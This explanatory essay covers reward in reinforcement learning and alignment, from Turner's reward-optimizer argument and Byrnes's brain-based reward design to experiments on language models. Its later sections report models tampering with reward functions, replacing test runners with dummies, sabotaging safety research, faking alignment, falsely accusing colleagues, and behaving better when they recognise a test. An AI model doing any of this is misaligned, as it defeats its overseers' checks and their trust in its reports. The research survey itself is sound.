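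Turner disagrees with that description. He says the usual term, "reward hacking", has covered two kinds of behaviour since 2016. One is specification gaming, in which a model earns reward in an unintended way, such as by printing the expected answers. The other is reward optimization, in which an agent tries to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function to always give the highest possible number. Turner's argument was about reward optimizers, and he maintains that nearly everything people have observed in language models is specification gaming.

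The distinction is sound in principle, but some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a model has to make a program run faster and instead alters the clock that times it. This resembles rewriting the reward function, because the model's reward depends on the clock's measurement. But the model would behave the same way whether it was aiming for the reward or only for a low number on the clock, having understood that to be the task.

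Turner has nevertheless withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only early in training, when the agent would not yet know what reward was. This is plausible for a robot that learns everything from scratch, and for children, who love their friends long before they learn about dopamine. But a language model is trained on a large amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, and some of that text explains reinforcement learning. The model can therefore have thoughts about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen them. Turner had written in the original essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

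He now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022. A language model knows what reward is, and it may also have read many stories in which clever machines want it, and may come to act like them. He also expects that it would be easy to deliberately make a model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer on its own.

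He has also stated what would prove him wrong. A credible published result would have to show that, across a variety of tasks, a trained model chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. This preference would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples of reward-seeking. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by editing the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. A second prediction would fail only if there were also good evidence that reward-seeking came from the training rather than from stories about AI, such as its appearance in a model that had never read about AI.

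If a model met these conditions, that would be strong evidence that Turner is wrong, but a model's failure to meet them is weaker evidence that he is right. A model might care only about reward and still fail them, because the easiest way to get reward could be to write plausible but careless answers, which requires no tampering. Turner himself says that nobody can yet reliably test why a model did something. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase from its training data.

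The philosopher De Font-Reaulx proposes another way for an agent to learn from reward without wanting it. He compares reward to the signals from the eye. Light on the retina helps you judge how far away a tree is, but your judgement is about the tree, not your retina. Similarly, he argues, a reward signal is evidence about how valuable something is, and the mind aims at the value. Stimulating your own reward system would then be like staring at an optical illusion to see a taller tree. His account also explains why information can change a desire without any new reward, as when you want a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

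De Font-Reaulx's theory avoids problems with two simpler views. On the first, people ultimately want only the innate reward signals that come from things like food and sex, which makes science and love just means of getting those signals. On the second, reward is whatever satisfies a person's goals. That view has to explain how people learn new goals, since learning seems to require a goal already. De Font-Reaulx does not claim that value exists outside the mind. His invented character Kurt aims at holiness, and one can explain what Kurt does whether or not anything is holy. This leaves open whether a trained network represents any such hidden quantity. The theory also allows for large mistakes, because the learner's estimates become accurate only if the reward is right on average. If healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar, more experience will not correct the error.

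### Four meanings of "good behaviour"

Calling a reward signal right or wrong requires a standard, and people often switch between several standards without noticing. A behaviour may be called good because it earns reward, because it helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, because it is what a designer wanted, or because it is morally good.

| Behaviour | Earns reward? | Helped ancestors reproduce? | Wanted by the designer? | Morally good? |
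|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person today drinks sugary drinks all day | Yes | A taste for sugar did | No designer | No |
| A couple raises an adopted child | Often | Probably not directly | No designer | Yes |
| A group robs its weaker neighbours | Often | Sometimes | No designer | No |
| A cleaning robot dumps dirt and collects it again | Yes | No ancestors | No | No |
| A program writes convincing letters for a fraudster | Yes | No ancestors | Yes | No |

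Even evolution could not make reward match reproduction exactly. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, explains in an essay for Asterisk that a reward for reproducing would come far too late to teach a young animal anything. Evolution instead produced rewards for things that tended to make later reproduction more likely, such as food, warmth, play and exploration, so an animal can get plenty of reward and still leave no descendants.

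The cleaning robot comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Its designer scores it by how much dirt it collects in a shift. Suppose the floor has 10 grams of dirt and each gram earns 1 point. A robot that cleans the floor and stops gets 10 points. One that then dumps the dirt and collects it again five times during the shift gets 60 and still leaves the floor clean.

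A better rule rewards the robot when the amount of dirt on the floor falls and penalizes it when the amount rises. Collecting 10 grams then earns 10 and dumping them loses 10, so the cycle earns nothing. The same arithmetic stops a homeostatic animal from starving itself for the pleasure of eating. But people with muddy shoes also add dirt, which lowers the robot's total, and the robot could prevent that loss by locking the door.

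The roboticist Anca Dragan gives another example in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. A robot sent to clean a room finds a beautifully built house of cards, and nothing in the instruction tells it to leave the cards alone. Dragan also mentions cars that should sometimes cross a double line, although California law forbids it. People know many such exceptions but have never listed them, so a designer who writes a reward function will leave most of them out.

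Asking people to rate situations brings a different problem, because a rating often includes what the rater expects to happen next. Suppose people give 0.95 to a robot holding a can above the bin, since the can is very likely to end up inside, and 1 to the finished job. These are sensible estimates of value. But if the designer uses them as the reward at each step, the robot gets 1 only once if it drops the can and finishes, while holding on to the can gets it 0.95 at each step, which adds up to more after two steps.

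Even a perfect match with the designer's wishes would not rule out the fraudster's program in the last row of the table. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel separates the technical question of how to give an artificial agent particular values from the normative question of which values it should have. A minimal answer to the normative question would tie AI to some plausible account of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while a more ambitious one would look for the best or most correct values. Rewards can help with the technical question once someone has answered the normative one.

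### Can one number express every goal?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If this is true, every goal, including a moral one, has a reward function that represents it. In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. The goal must rank every pair of possible outcomes, and the rankings must not be circular. It must also meet conditions about chance, extremes and time, which ordinary moral goals can violate.

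The condition about chance is that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, should not change which one is better. Suppose a parent has one toy and two children who want it equally. If giving it to either child has a reward of 1, tossing a coin has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so a parent who maximises expected reward has no reason to toss the coin. Many parents would prefer to toss it because that is fairer. An engineer can account for this preference by treating "won the toy in a fair toss" and "got the toy" as different outcomes, but somebody must first notice that fairness matters and add it to the description of the outcome.

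The condition about extremes rules out anything that is infinitely more important than everything else. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each can it clears away and −1,000,000 for injuring someone. To clear one more can, it will accept any risk of injury below one in a million. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but never reduces it to zero. No ordinary reward function can represent the goal of someone who thinks that no amount of tidiness justifies any risk to a person. Few people live by such a rule, since they accept the risk of injuring someone when they drive to buy things they could do without.

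The condition about time is roughly that putting the same event before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them but should not reverse the preference. Goals that depend on the past can break this condition if the agent has no record of it. Suppose a robot has to drive down two corridors and may keep to the left or the right, as long as it does the same in both. The designer sets a reward for each side of each corridor. Left-left beats left-right only if keeping left in the second corridor earns more than keeping right, and right-right beats right-left only if it earns less, so no choice of rewards works. The problem disappears if the robot's situation includes which side it chose in the first corridor.

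So a designer can often defend the hypothesis by describing outcomes and situations in more detail. This makes the hypothesis useful in engineering, but it weakens the idea that reward defines the goal, because the designer makes the important decisions when writing the description. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise the deeper objection that some human values have no common scale, so a person who is neither confused nor indifferent may still be unable to rank two outcomes. Methods that train language models on human judgements usually assume that a reward or utility function represents people's preferences well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with norms appropriate to its role, such as those for a good assistant.

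The hypothesis also does not address which goals are worth having. A reward function can represent the goals of a fraudster who ranks outcomes consistently, weighs risks sensibly and cares about the future.

### Is a rewarding life a good one?

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only suffering is bad in itself. A hedonist might therefore argue that reward is more than a training signal. Food, warmth and company are rewarding, and they also feel good. When they stop feeling good, as in severe depression, something has clearly gone wrong in a person's life, even if they still have friends and achievements. If pleasure is what makes other goods worth having, a signal that tracked pleasure would track what is good.

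The usual objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, which would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. Many philosophers judge that a life inside it would not be good, however pleasant. Hedonists reply that people may simply dislike giving up the life they know. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could return to reality. About half chose to stay. This weakens the objection, because nearly everyone should have left if contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought. But it only partly supports the hedonists, since about half chose to give up the life they knew for a real one.

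The hedonist's argument has a larger gap here because it supports the value of pleasure, and reward can occur without pleasure, as when cocaine users pressed a button for doses too small to feel. Adding a million to every reward in a training program also wouldn't make an artificial agent happier on any account of happiness.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin examines a more practical version of the idea in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*. Russell has suggested that AI systems should learn what people value and promote it. People value things in many ways, so an AI system might learn from their choices, their considered judgements or the reward functions in their brains. Butlin asks whether human reward functions would be a good target. He takes a person's reward function to be their innate tendency to treat some things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. On this view, food, sex and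 some kinds of social contact are rewards from birth, while people have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends.

He counts a target as good only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. He tests this against a list of goods philosophers have proposed, such as pleasure, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement. If social rewards require real friends and family, a life high in reward would include good relationships, enough food and little physical suffering. Knowledge and achievement seem more likely to be missing. However, some researchers think that progress in learning is itself rewarding, which would explain why people explore and play without any other incentive. If so, a life high in reward would include knowledge and skill too.

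Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. In standard theory, reward comes to the agent from outside, but a brain has to produce its own reward signals from what it senses. If the "agent" is only the part of the brain that receives those signals, electrical stimulation could give it a life of very high reward. Different learning systems in the brain may also use different reward functions, so there may be no single function for an AI system to learn. People may not have reward functions at all if reinforcement learning is a poor model of human choice.

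The hopeful part of Butlin's assessment depends heavily on the assumption that social rewards require real friends. A program that flatters its user at the right moments might set off the same reward signals. An AI system that aimed at high reward for people would then have a reason to flatter them, since flattery is easier to provide than friendship. Butlin's criterion also covers only what is good for one person, so a life could meet it and still be unjust to everyone else.

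An AI system would also have trouble working out a person's reward function. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal it, because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as values. Someone who refuses a plate of mushrooms may dislike mushrooms, or may love them but believe that these are poisonous. People have the same problem when they interpret their own bodies, since a racing heart can seem like attraction or the after-effect of exercise. Asking people doesn't solve the problem either, because their reports are a poor guide to their preferences.

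### Copying the brain's reward function

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks engineers should study the part of the brain that produces rewards. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), from his series on the safety of brain-like AI, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus and striatum. Its outputs are useless early in life, and it learns nearly all its skills from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists largely of circuits that genes specify. It controls some behaviour directly and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

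On this theory, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status largely because their steering subsystems reward different things. Byrnes uses vision to explain why the steering subsystem needs its own senses. A dark, growing shape overhead often means a bird is attacking, and mice seem to have an inborn circuit that makes them run. Genes could not wire that response to the visual cortex, because they cannot specify in advance which cells there will learn to represent birds.

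Social rewards are harder to explain. Marblestone says he would feel ashamed if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, but no inborn circuit can contain the idea of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose an infant cries whenever an adult shouts. An assessor that predicts crying will strengthen its inputs from whichever cells were active before the shouting, such as those that represent an angry face. Years later, the thought of disappointing a colleague may activate some of the same cells. The assessor then predicts distress, and the steering subsystem can respond to that prediction without representing colleagues.

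Some evidence fits this picture. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect many specialised inborn circuits. Songbirds show that a brain can produce rewards by a complicated internal comparison. A young bird's dopamine neurons respond to how closely its song matches its memory of an adult's song, and these error signals are suppressed when it sings to a mate. But Marblestone, who supports the theory, says its details are far from validated. Testing them would probably require large brain-mapping projects that take years.

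Byrnes divides the drives that an AI designer could put in a steering subsystem into three groups. Some, such as curiosity, may be necessary for a machine to become generally intelligent. Others, including compassion, guilt and a sense of fairness, are normal in people but not necessary for intelligence. His evidence is that some sociopaths understand the world very well, make elaborate plans and can answer questions about ethics correctly, but have no desire to act on the answers. The third group is drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. Byrnes expects that drive to work while the machine is weak and to fail disastrously once the machine can borrow money or break into the bank's website.

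He expects designers to use invented drives by default because they are easy to write and produce impressive results. He has therefore called for a research field devoted to reward function design. Reinforcement learning textbooks explain at length how to maximise a reward but say very little about what the reward should be. He thinks neuroscientists who work with AI researchers likewise mostly study how rewards change the cortex and striatum, instead of how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce them.

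Lying shows why the choice of reward is difficult. An AI system is penalised for a lie only when somebody catches it. Suppose a lie brings a reward of 3, the penalty is 10 and people catch one lie in five. The average reward for lying is 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1, so training strengthens lying. If people catch two lies in five, the average is −1 and training weakens lying. But it weakens obvious lies most, and an agent that can tell which lies people will miss can keep telling those.

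In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on what an agent visibly does or on the state of the world. Curiosity is an exception, because it rewards a change in what the agent knows. Byrnes thinks human social drives are exceptions too. A person can feel guilty about a lie that nobody will discover, which suggests the brain's reward depends partly on the person's own thoughts. If engineers knew how the brain does this, they might be able to give a machine a motive for honesty that does not depend on being watched. The danger is that a machine rewarded for its thoughts might learn to think about its lies in ways the reward function does not detect, as people do when they make excuses.

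Sennesh and Ramstead also want to start from biology, but with a much simpler animal. The worm *C. elegans* moves towards some chemicals and away from others, and it does not learn to connect events over time as mammals do. Its behaviour therefore reflects what attracts it now rather than what it predicts. In their model, the reward is the rate of change in the logarithm of a chemical's concentration, so a rise from 10 to 20 units counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200 over the same time. They hope to work up from such signals to human feelings. This would be easier to test than a theory of guilt, but guilt cannot be studied in a worm, and the step to human feelings matters most for AI.

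### Human text and human cruelty

A common objection to Byrnes's programme is that engineers already have an easier way to give machines something like human motives. A language model learns from text by people who had human drives, and it picks up their manners, their ideas of fairness and their ways of comforting one another. Later training can bring out a helpful character that the model has already learned to imitate, without anyone first having to find the circuit for compassion. Marblestone accepts that if sufficiently large language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's theory has little to contribute to AI safety. Byrnes predicts that they will not be enough and that researchers will move to more brain-like designs that keep learning throughout their lives. Much of the practical case for his programme depends on this prediction.

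Even for language models, training text does not fully determine behaviour. It includes the words of bullies and fraudsters, so something has to select which characters the model imitates. The more reinforcement learning a model receives after training on text, the more its behaviour will depend on the reward function. A model that learned honesty from books can still lose it if lying receives an average reward of 1.

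The other objection is that human drives also produce cruelty. Byrnes's list of social instincts includes jealousy and the desire for status alongside sympathy and guilt. Loyalty to a group can make people kinder to its members and more willing to harm outsiders. In 2011 David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology used light to activate cells in part of the hypothalamus of male mice. The mice attacked females, which they would not normally do, and even an inflated glove. That region is part of the steering subsystem, just as circuits for affection are. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that the maternal instinct makes him more optimistic about AI, because it lets a baby control a more intelligent and powerful mother. But in many species, mothers are also more likely than usual to attack anyone who comes near their young.

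Byrnes wants to find the human drives that make people care about others and leave out the rest. Choosing among drives this way would require a moral standard from outside the brain's reward function, because that function rewards revenge as well as kindness. Byrnes argues that a desire to be good must rest on some innate drive. In his example, a person who is told they ought to put pebbles in their ears can keep asking why forever unless the advice appeals to some motive they have. This may explain why people want to act ethically, but Byrnes says explicitly that he is not taking a position on whether there are facts about what is ethical.

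It may also be impossible to copy the kind drives on their own. Sympathy for a victim often leads to anger at whoever caused the harm, and if the brain produces both with the same circuits, an engineer who removed the anger might weaken the sympathy. Byrnes admits that nobody knows how the brain implements any of these social drives and that the circuits could be a complicated mess. Human kindness also developed among people of roughly similar strength, who could punish one another for behaving badly. A machine with the same drives and far more power would be in a position few humans have held, and many of those humans treated other people terribly.

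## Experiments on trained language models: what rewarded shortcuts teach

Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function for guilt or compassion, so engineers train language models with simpler rewards, such as 1 for code that passes its tests. Jose and Stastny point out in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that such rewards are imperfect. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models were earning them through shortcuts. Training then strengthens the shortcut, and several groups have tried to find out what else it strengthens.

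### A correct reward and the wrong lesson

An agent can learn the wrong aim even from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave a game-playing agent a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. After they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles skilfully, so its skills had carried over to the new levels without the intended aim.

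The remedy is more varied training, as it is for the rat that twitched on every left turn. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins placed at varying points in only the last fifth.

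The same reward also affected two parts of the agent differently. Its policy learned to move right, while its values became linked to a particular location. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned nothing and the delay reduced its discounted reward.

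### From small shortcuts to other misconduct

In experiments on language models, researchers have mostly asked whether one kind of cheating leads to worse kinds. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried to lead Claude step by step to change its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, although the reward function was obviously faulty. Turner reasonably takes this to support his view that training does not readily produce reward optimizers. But at that rate a model would still tamper about 240 times in a million similar tasks, and the result comes from a 2024 model.

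Mia Taylor and colleagues tested milder shortcuts in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They fine-tuned models on invented conversations in which an assistant games the way its work is scored, for example by filling an essay with keywords because the marker counts them. Many of the tasks were unrelated to computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models went on to game unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones, sometimes more blatantly than in the examples. Some models, but not all, also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to gaming.

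Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it, also in 2025, by fine-tuning models to write insecure code. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the spread by training on Taylor's conversations and found no spread after training on similar conversations without the gaming. More surprisingly, training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced some emergent misalignment.

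These fine-tuning experiments all trained models to imitate finished examples, without any reward. The results therefore show what models can learn from copying a shortcut, but not what they learn when a shortcut earns them reward.

### Anthropic's coding experiment

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which the models did learn from rewards. The researchers used coding tasks from the company's real training where a few tricks, such as ending the program before the tests ran, would pass the tests without solving the problem. Claude reportedly had great difficulty finding such tricks unaided, so the researchers either described them in the prompt or first trained the model on invented documents about them.

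Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to getting code to pass. They cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Some pretended to share their developers' aims. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that later safety training on chat conversations removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

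### Attempts to repeat it

Other researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights or its training tasks. The closest attempt is *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, in which Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on difficult programming problems. The models could cheat on these problems in three ways. In one version, the prompt described the three tricks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most training settings.

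The spread was much less consistent. In one test by Golechha and colleagues, the model works as a trading assistant and can get its role expanded by falsely claiming that a human colleague broke the rules. A version of Olmo, an open model with 7 billion weights, did so in 65% of trials after training on documents about the tricks and then on the coding tasks. Its average score over six tests of misconduct was 12.8%, the highest in that version of the experiment, but would have been about 2.4% without the trading test. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt that described the tricks, the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, became significantly less misaligned than its comparison model.

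Yudelson and Ivanov found that cheating on coding tasks did not spread to other kinds of misconduct. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, on a wide variety of coding tasks without telling them about any tricks. Both models learned to cheat, and one trick was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. They also cheated more than before on unfamiliar tasks. On Anthropic's six tests of misconduct, both scored about zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training.

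Jose and Stastny did find that cheating spread to other misconduct. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong, so honest solutions failed and only cheating earned the reward. In five training runs, the model's misconduct rose as it learned to cheat, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to.

| Experiment | Models | How the models learned about the tricks | Spread to other misconduct |
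|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Documents or prompt | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Documents, prompt or both | Present but inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 | Their own trial and error | Essentially none |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | Clear |

The choice of models probably does not explain Yudelson and Ivanov's result, because both models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned to write insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a collection of separate tricks, while documents about "reward hacking" may teach a model to see cheating as a single trait of a bad character. The table fits this idea if a description in the prompt can have the same effect as a document. But the experiments also differed in their tasks and training methods,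 and Yudelson and Ivanov accept that they may not have trained hard enough. A fair test would train the same model on the same tasks with and without a description of the tricks.

### What happens when the prompt permits cheating

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could reduce the spread from cheating to other misconduct without stopping the cheating itself. They added a sentence to the training prompt that presented the shortcuts as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat and earned its reward, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. Researchers call the method inoculation prompting, because deliberate, harmless exposure to the bad behaviour protects against something worse. Anthropic says it has begun to use the method in training Claude.

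Jose and Stastny confirmed the effect in Llama. One of their prompts told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Models trained with such prompts cheated as the others did, but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat.

MacDiarmid and colleagues explain the result by what the model learned before reinforcement learning. In the text it was trained on, people and machines that cheat often also lie and do harm. If the prompt does not allow cheating, a cheating answer is what a dishonest assistant would write, so rewarding it makes the model more like that assistant in general. If the prompt allows cheating, an obedient assistant would write the same answer, so the same reward strengthens the association with obedience instead.

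In another experiment by Jose and Stastny, rewarding a model for one behavior also strengthened a second behavior that the researchers had taught it to associate with the first. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents claiming that models that cheat on tests tend to judge actions by their consequences. They trained Llama on the documents and then rewarded it for cheating on the coding problems. Afterwards it justified its answers to moral questions by consequences much more often, although it had never been rewarded for a moral opinion. Neither the documents nor the reward alone had this effect.

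### Less to learn, or something different to learn

Tan and colleagues propose a simpler mechanism. They tested it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, but still often in capitals. They argue that the line makes the Spanish unsurprising, so learning to produce it requires little change to the model's general habits.

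The one-weight model from the theory of policy-gradient updates illustrates the size of this effect. If a model cheats with probability 0.1 after an ordinary prompt and 0.9 after one that asks for cheating, the gradient from fine-tuning on an example of cheating is 1 minus that probability, or 0.9 with the ordinary prompt and 0.1 with the one that asks for cheating. The example with permission to cheat therefore changes the weight only one-ninth as much.

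In reinforcement learning, the model with permission also produces the rewarded answer nine times as often, so at first the average change per attempt is the same in both cases. But the model with permission needs only about a third as much total change to reach a cheating rate of 0.99, because its weight has to rise from 2.2 to 4.6 rather than from −2.2 to 4.6. If the spread depends on how far training has to move the model, permission should reduce it.

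However, the amount of change cannot be the whole explanation. Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance, by training Llama on about 56,000 documents that described cheating on tests as a way to help developers find weak points. The model came to speak well of such cheating, even when an opponent argued against it, and rated its own cheating answers more favourably. It then learned to cheat sooner than the original model, so training presumably had less to change. Yet it ended up more misaligned. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined scale of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents.

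Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could add a new association but could not remove the old one between cheating and bad character, and may have strengthened it. Permission in the prompt still worked on this model, although one version of the permission had become unreliable. They tested only one model and one set of tasks. The documents were also few compared with the text Llama originally learned from, so a larger set of documents might work better.

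The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that passed a visible test by just returning the expected answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later cheated less on ordinary prompts and solved more problems correctly. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. In their other experiments, the prompts that drew out the most bad behaviour before training generally did the most to prevent it afterwards. But in an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one effective prompt much less effective.

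The evidence from reinforcement learning on open models is mixed. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on the smaller Olmo model, and in two of the tests misconduct was highest with prompts meant to prevent it. They later agreed with a reader that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much. Results also differ when the prompt condemns the shortcut. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (2026), an earlier post by Jose, reports that Anthropic found misconduct spread further in reinforcement learning when the prompt described cheating as misaligned, but that he could not reproduce this by fine-tuning on examples. Yudelson and Ivanov told their models during reinforcement learning that cheating was evil. The models cheated less for a short time and then resumed, but showed no other misconduct.

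### When the permission becomes a trigger

Permission may also confine the bad behaviour to certain situations instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers added a note to the questions saying that the answer was for a class and for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, including one that said women belong in the kitchen.

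In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless personal facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in the same format as the training examples. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models gave that name nearly every time with the instruction, but rarely or never without it. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often led them to give the name. The models had apparently linked the persona to the words of the instruction more than to its meaning.

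Anthropic's method differs from these experiments in two ways that should help. Its models learn from answers they write themselves, and they reason before they answer. Dubiński and colleagues tested each feature separately. They trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with permission to do so, and then asked them about other things.

| Change to the training | Misaligned answers before the change | After the change |
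|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 learns from its own answers, not another model's | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 learns from answers that include reasoning | 18.4% | 3.1% |

These figures are for prompts that repeated the permission word for word. Both changes helped, but neither removed the problem. Part of the second improvement did not come from the reasoning itself, because the rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers kept the format of the reasoning and deleted its content. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured their 75 to 90% reduction with prompts that left the permission out, so the figure does not measure how their models would behave if a user wrote something similar to it. Nobody has yet tested this thoroughly with full reinforcement learning.

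Two newer methods change how engineers give the permission. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) describes collecting answers to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training the model as though the prompts had permitted it. This reduced flattery and several kinds of cheating on code. In *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the permitting sentence with a small, removable set of weights. They train these weights to produce the bad behaviour, attach them while the model learns its task, and discard them afterwards.

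### What behaviour leaves unsettled

Langosco and colleagues were able to move the coin and see what their agent had learned. A language model's possible motives are harder to tell apart, because a desire for reward, a desire to pass the tests and habit can all produce the same program.

Yudelson and Ivanov tested whether their models had learned a general drive for reward by giving them unfamiliar tasks with scores they could game. The models gamed the scores more often than before training, mainly when the task resembled their training or the scoring was obvious. In one maze task, the models could search the computer for the file that calculated the reward. They rarely looked for it, but they exploited it the few times they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had not learned a strong, general drive. They may be right, but a model that had such a drive and was bad at searching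 would also game the easy tasks and usually fail to game the rest. The training also slightly penalised long answers, which may have discouraged the models from exploring.

A model's written reasoning can help reveal cheating, but not reliably. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it did so, while Kimi cheated without ever announcing it. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model worked honestly at the problem in its reasoning and then submitted a trick. This seemed to happen more often when training penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour, although they compared only a few runs.

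Tests can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Golechha and colleagues added sentences to the prompts of a badly behaved Olmo model. Sentences suggesting that it was being tested reduced its misconduct more than sentences asking it to behave well. The effects were small, and the study covered only two models. If the result holds, a low misconduct score may partly mean that the model recognised the test.

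Asking the model directly is no more reliable. After training on Jose and Stastny's 56,000 documents, Llama's answers consistently described cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour, which suggested that rewarding it for cheating would do little further harm. But after that reward, it scored worse on all ten measures of misconduct than the model that had never been trained on the documents.
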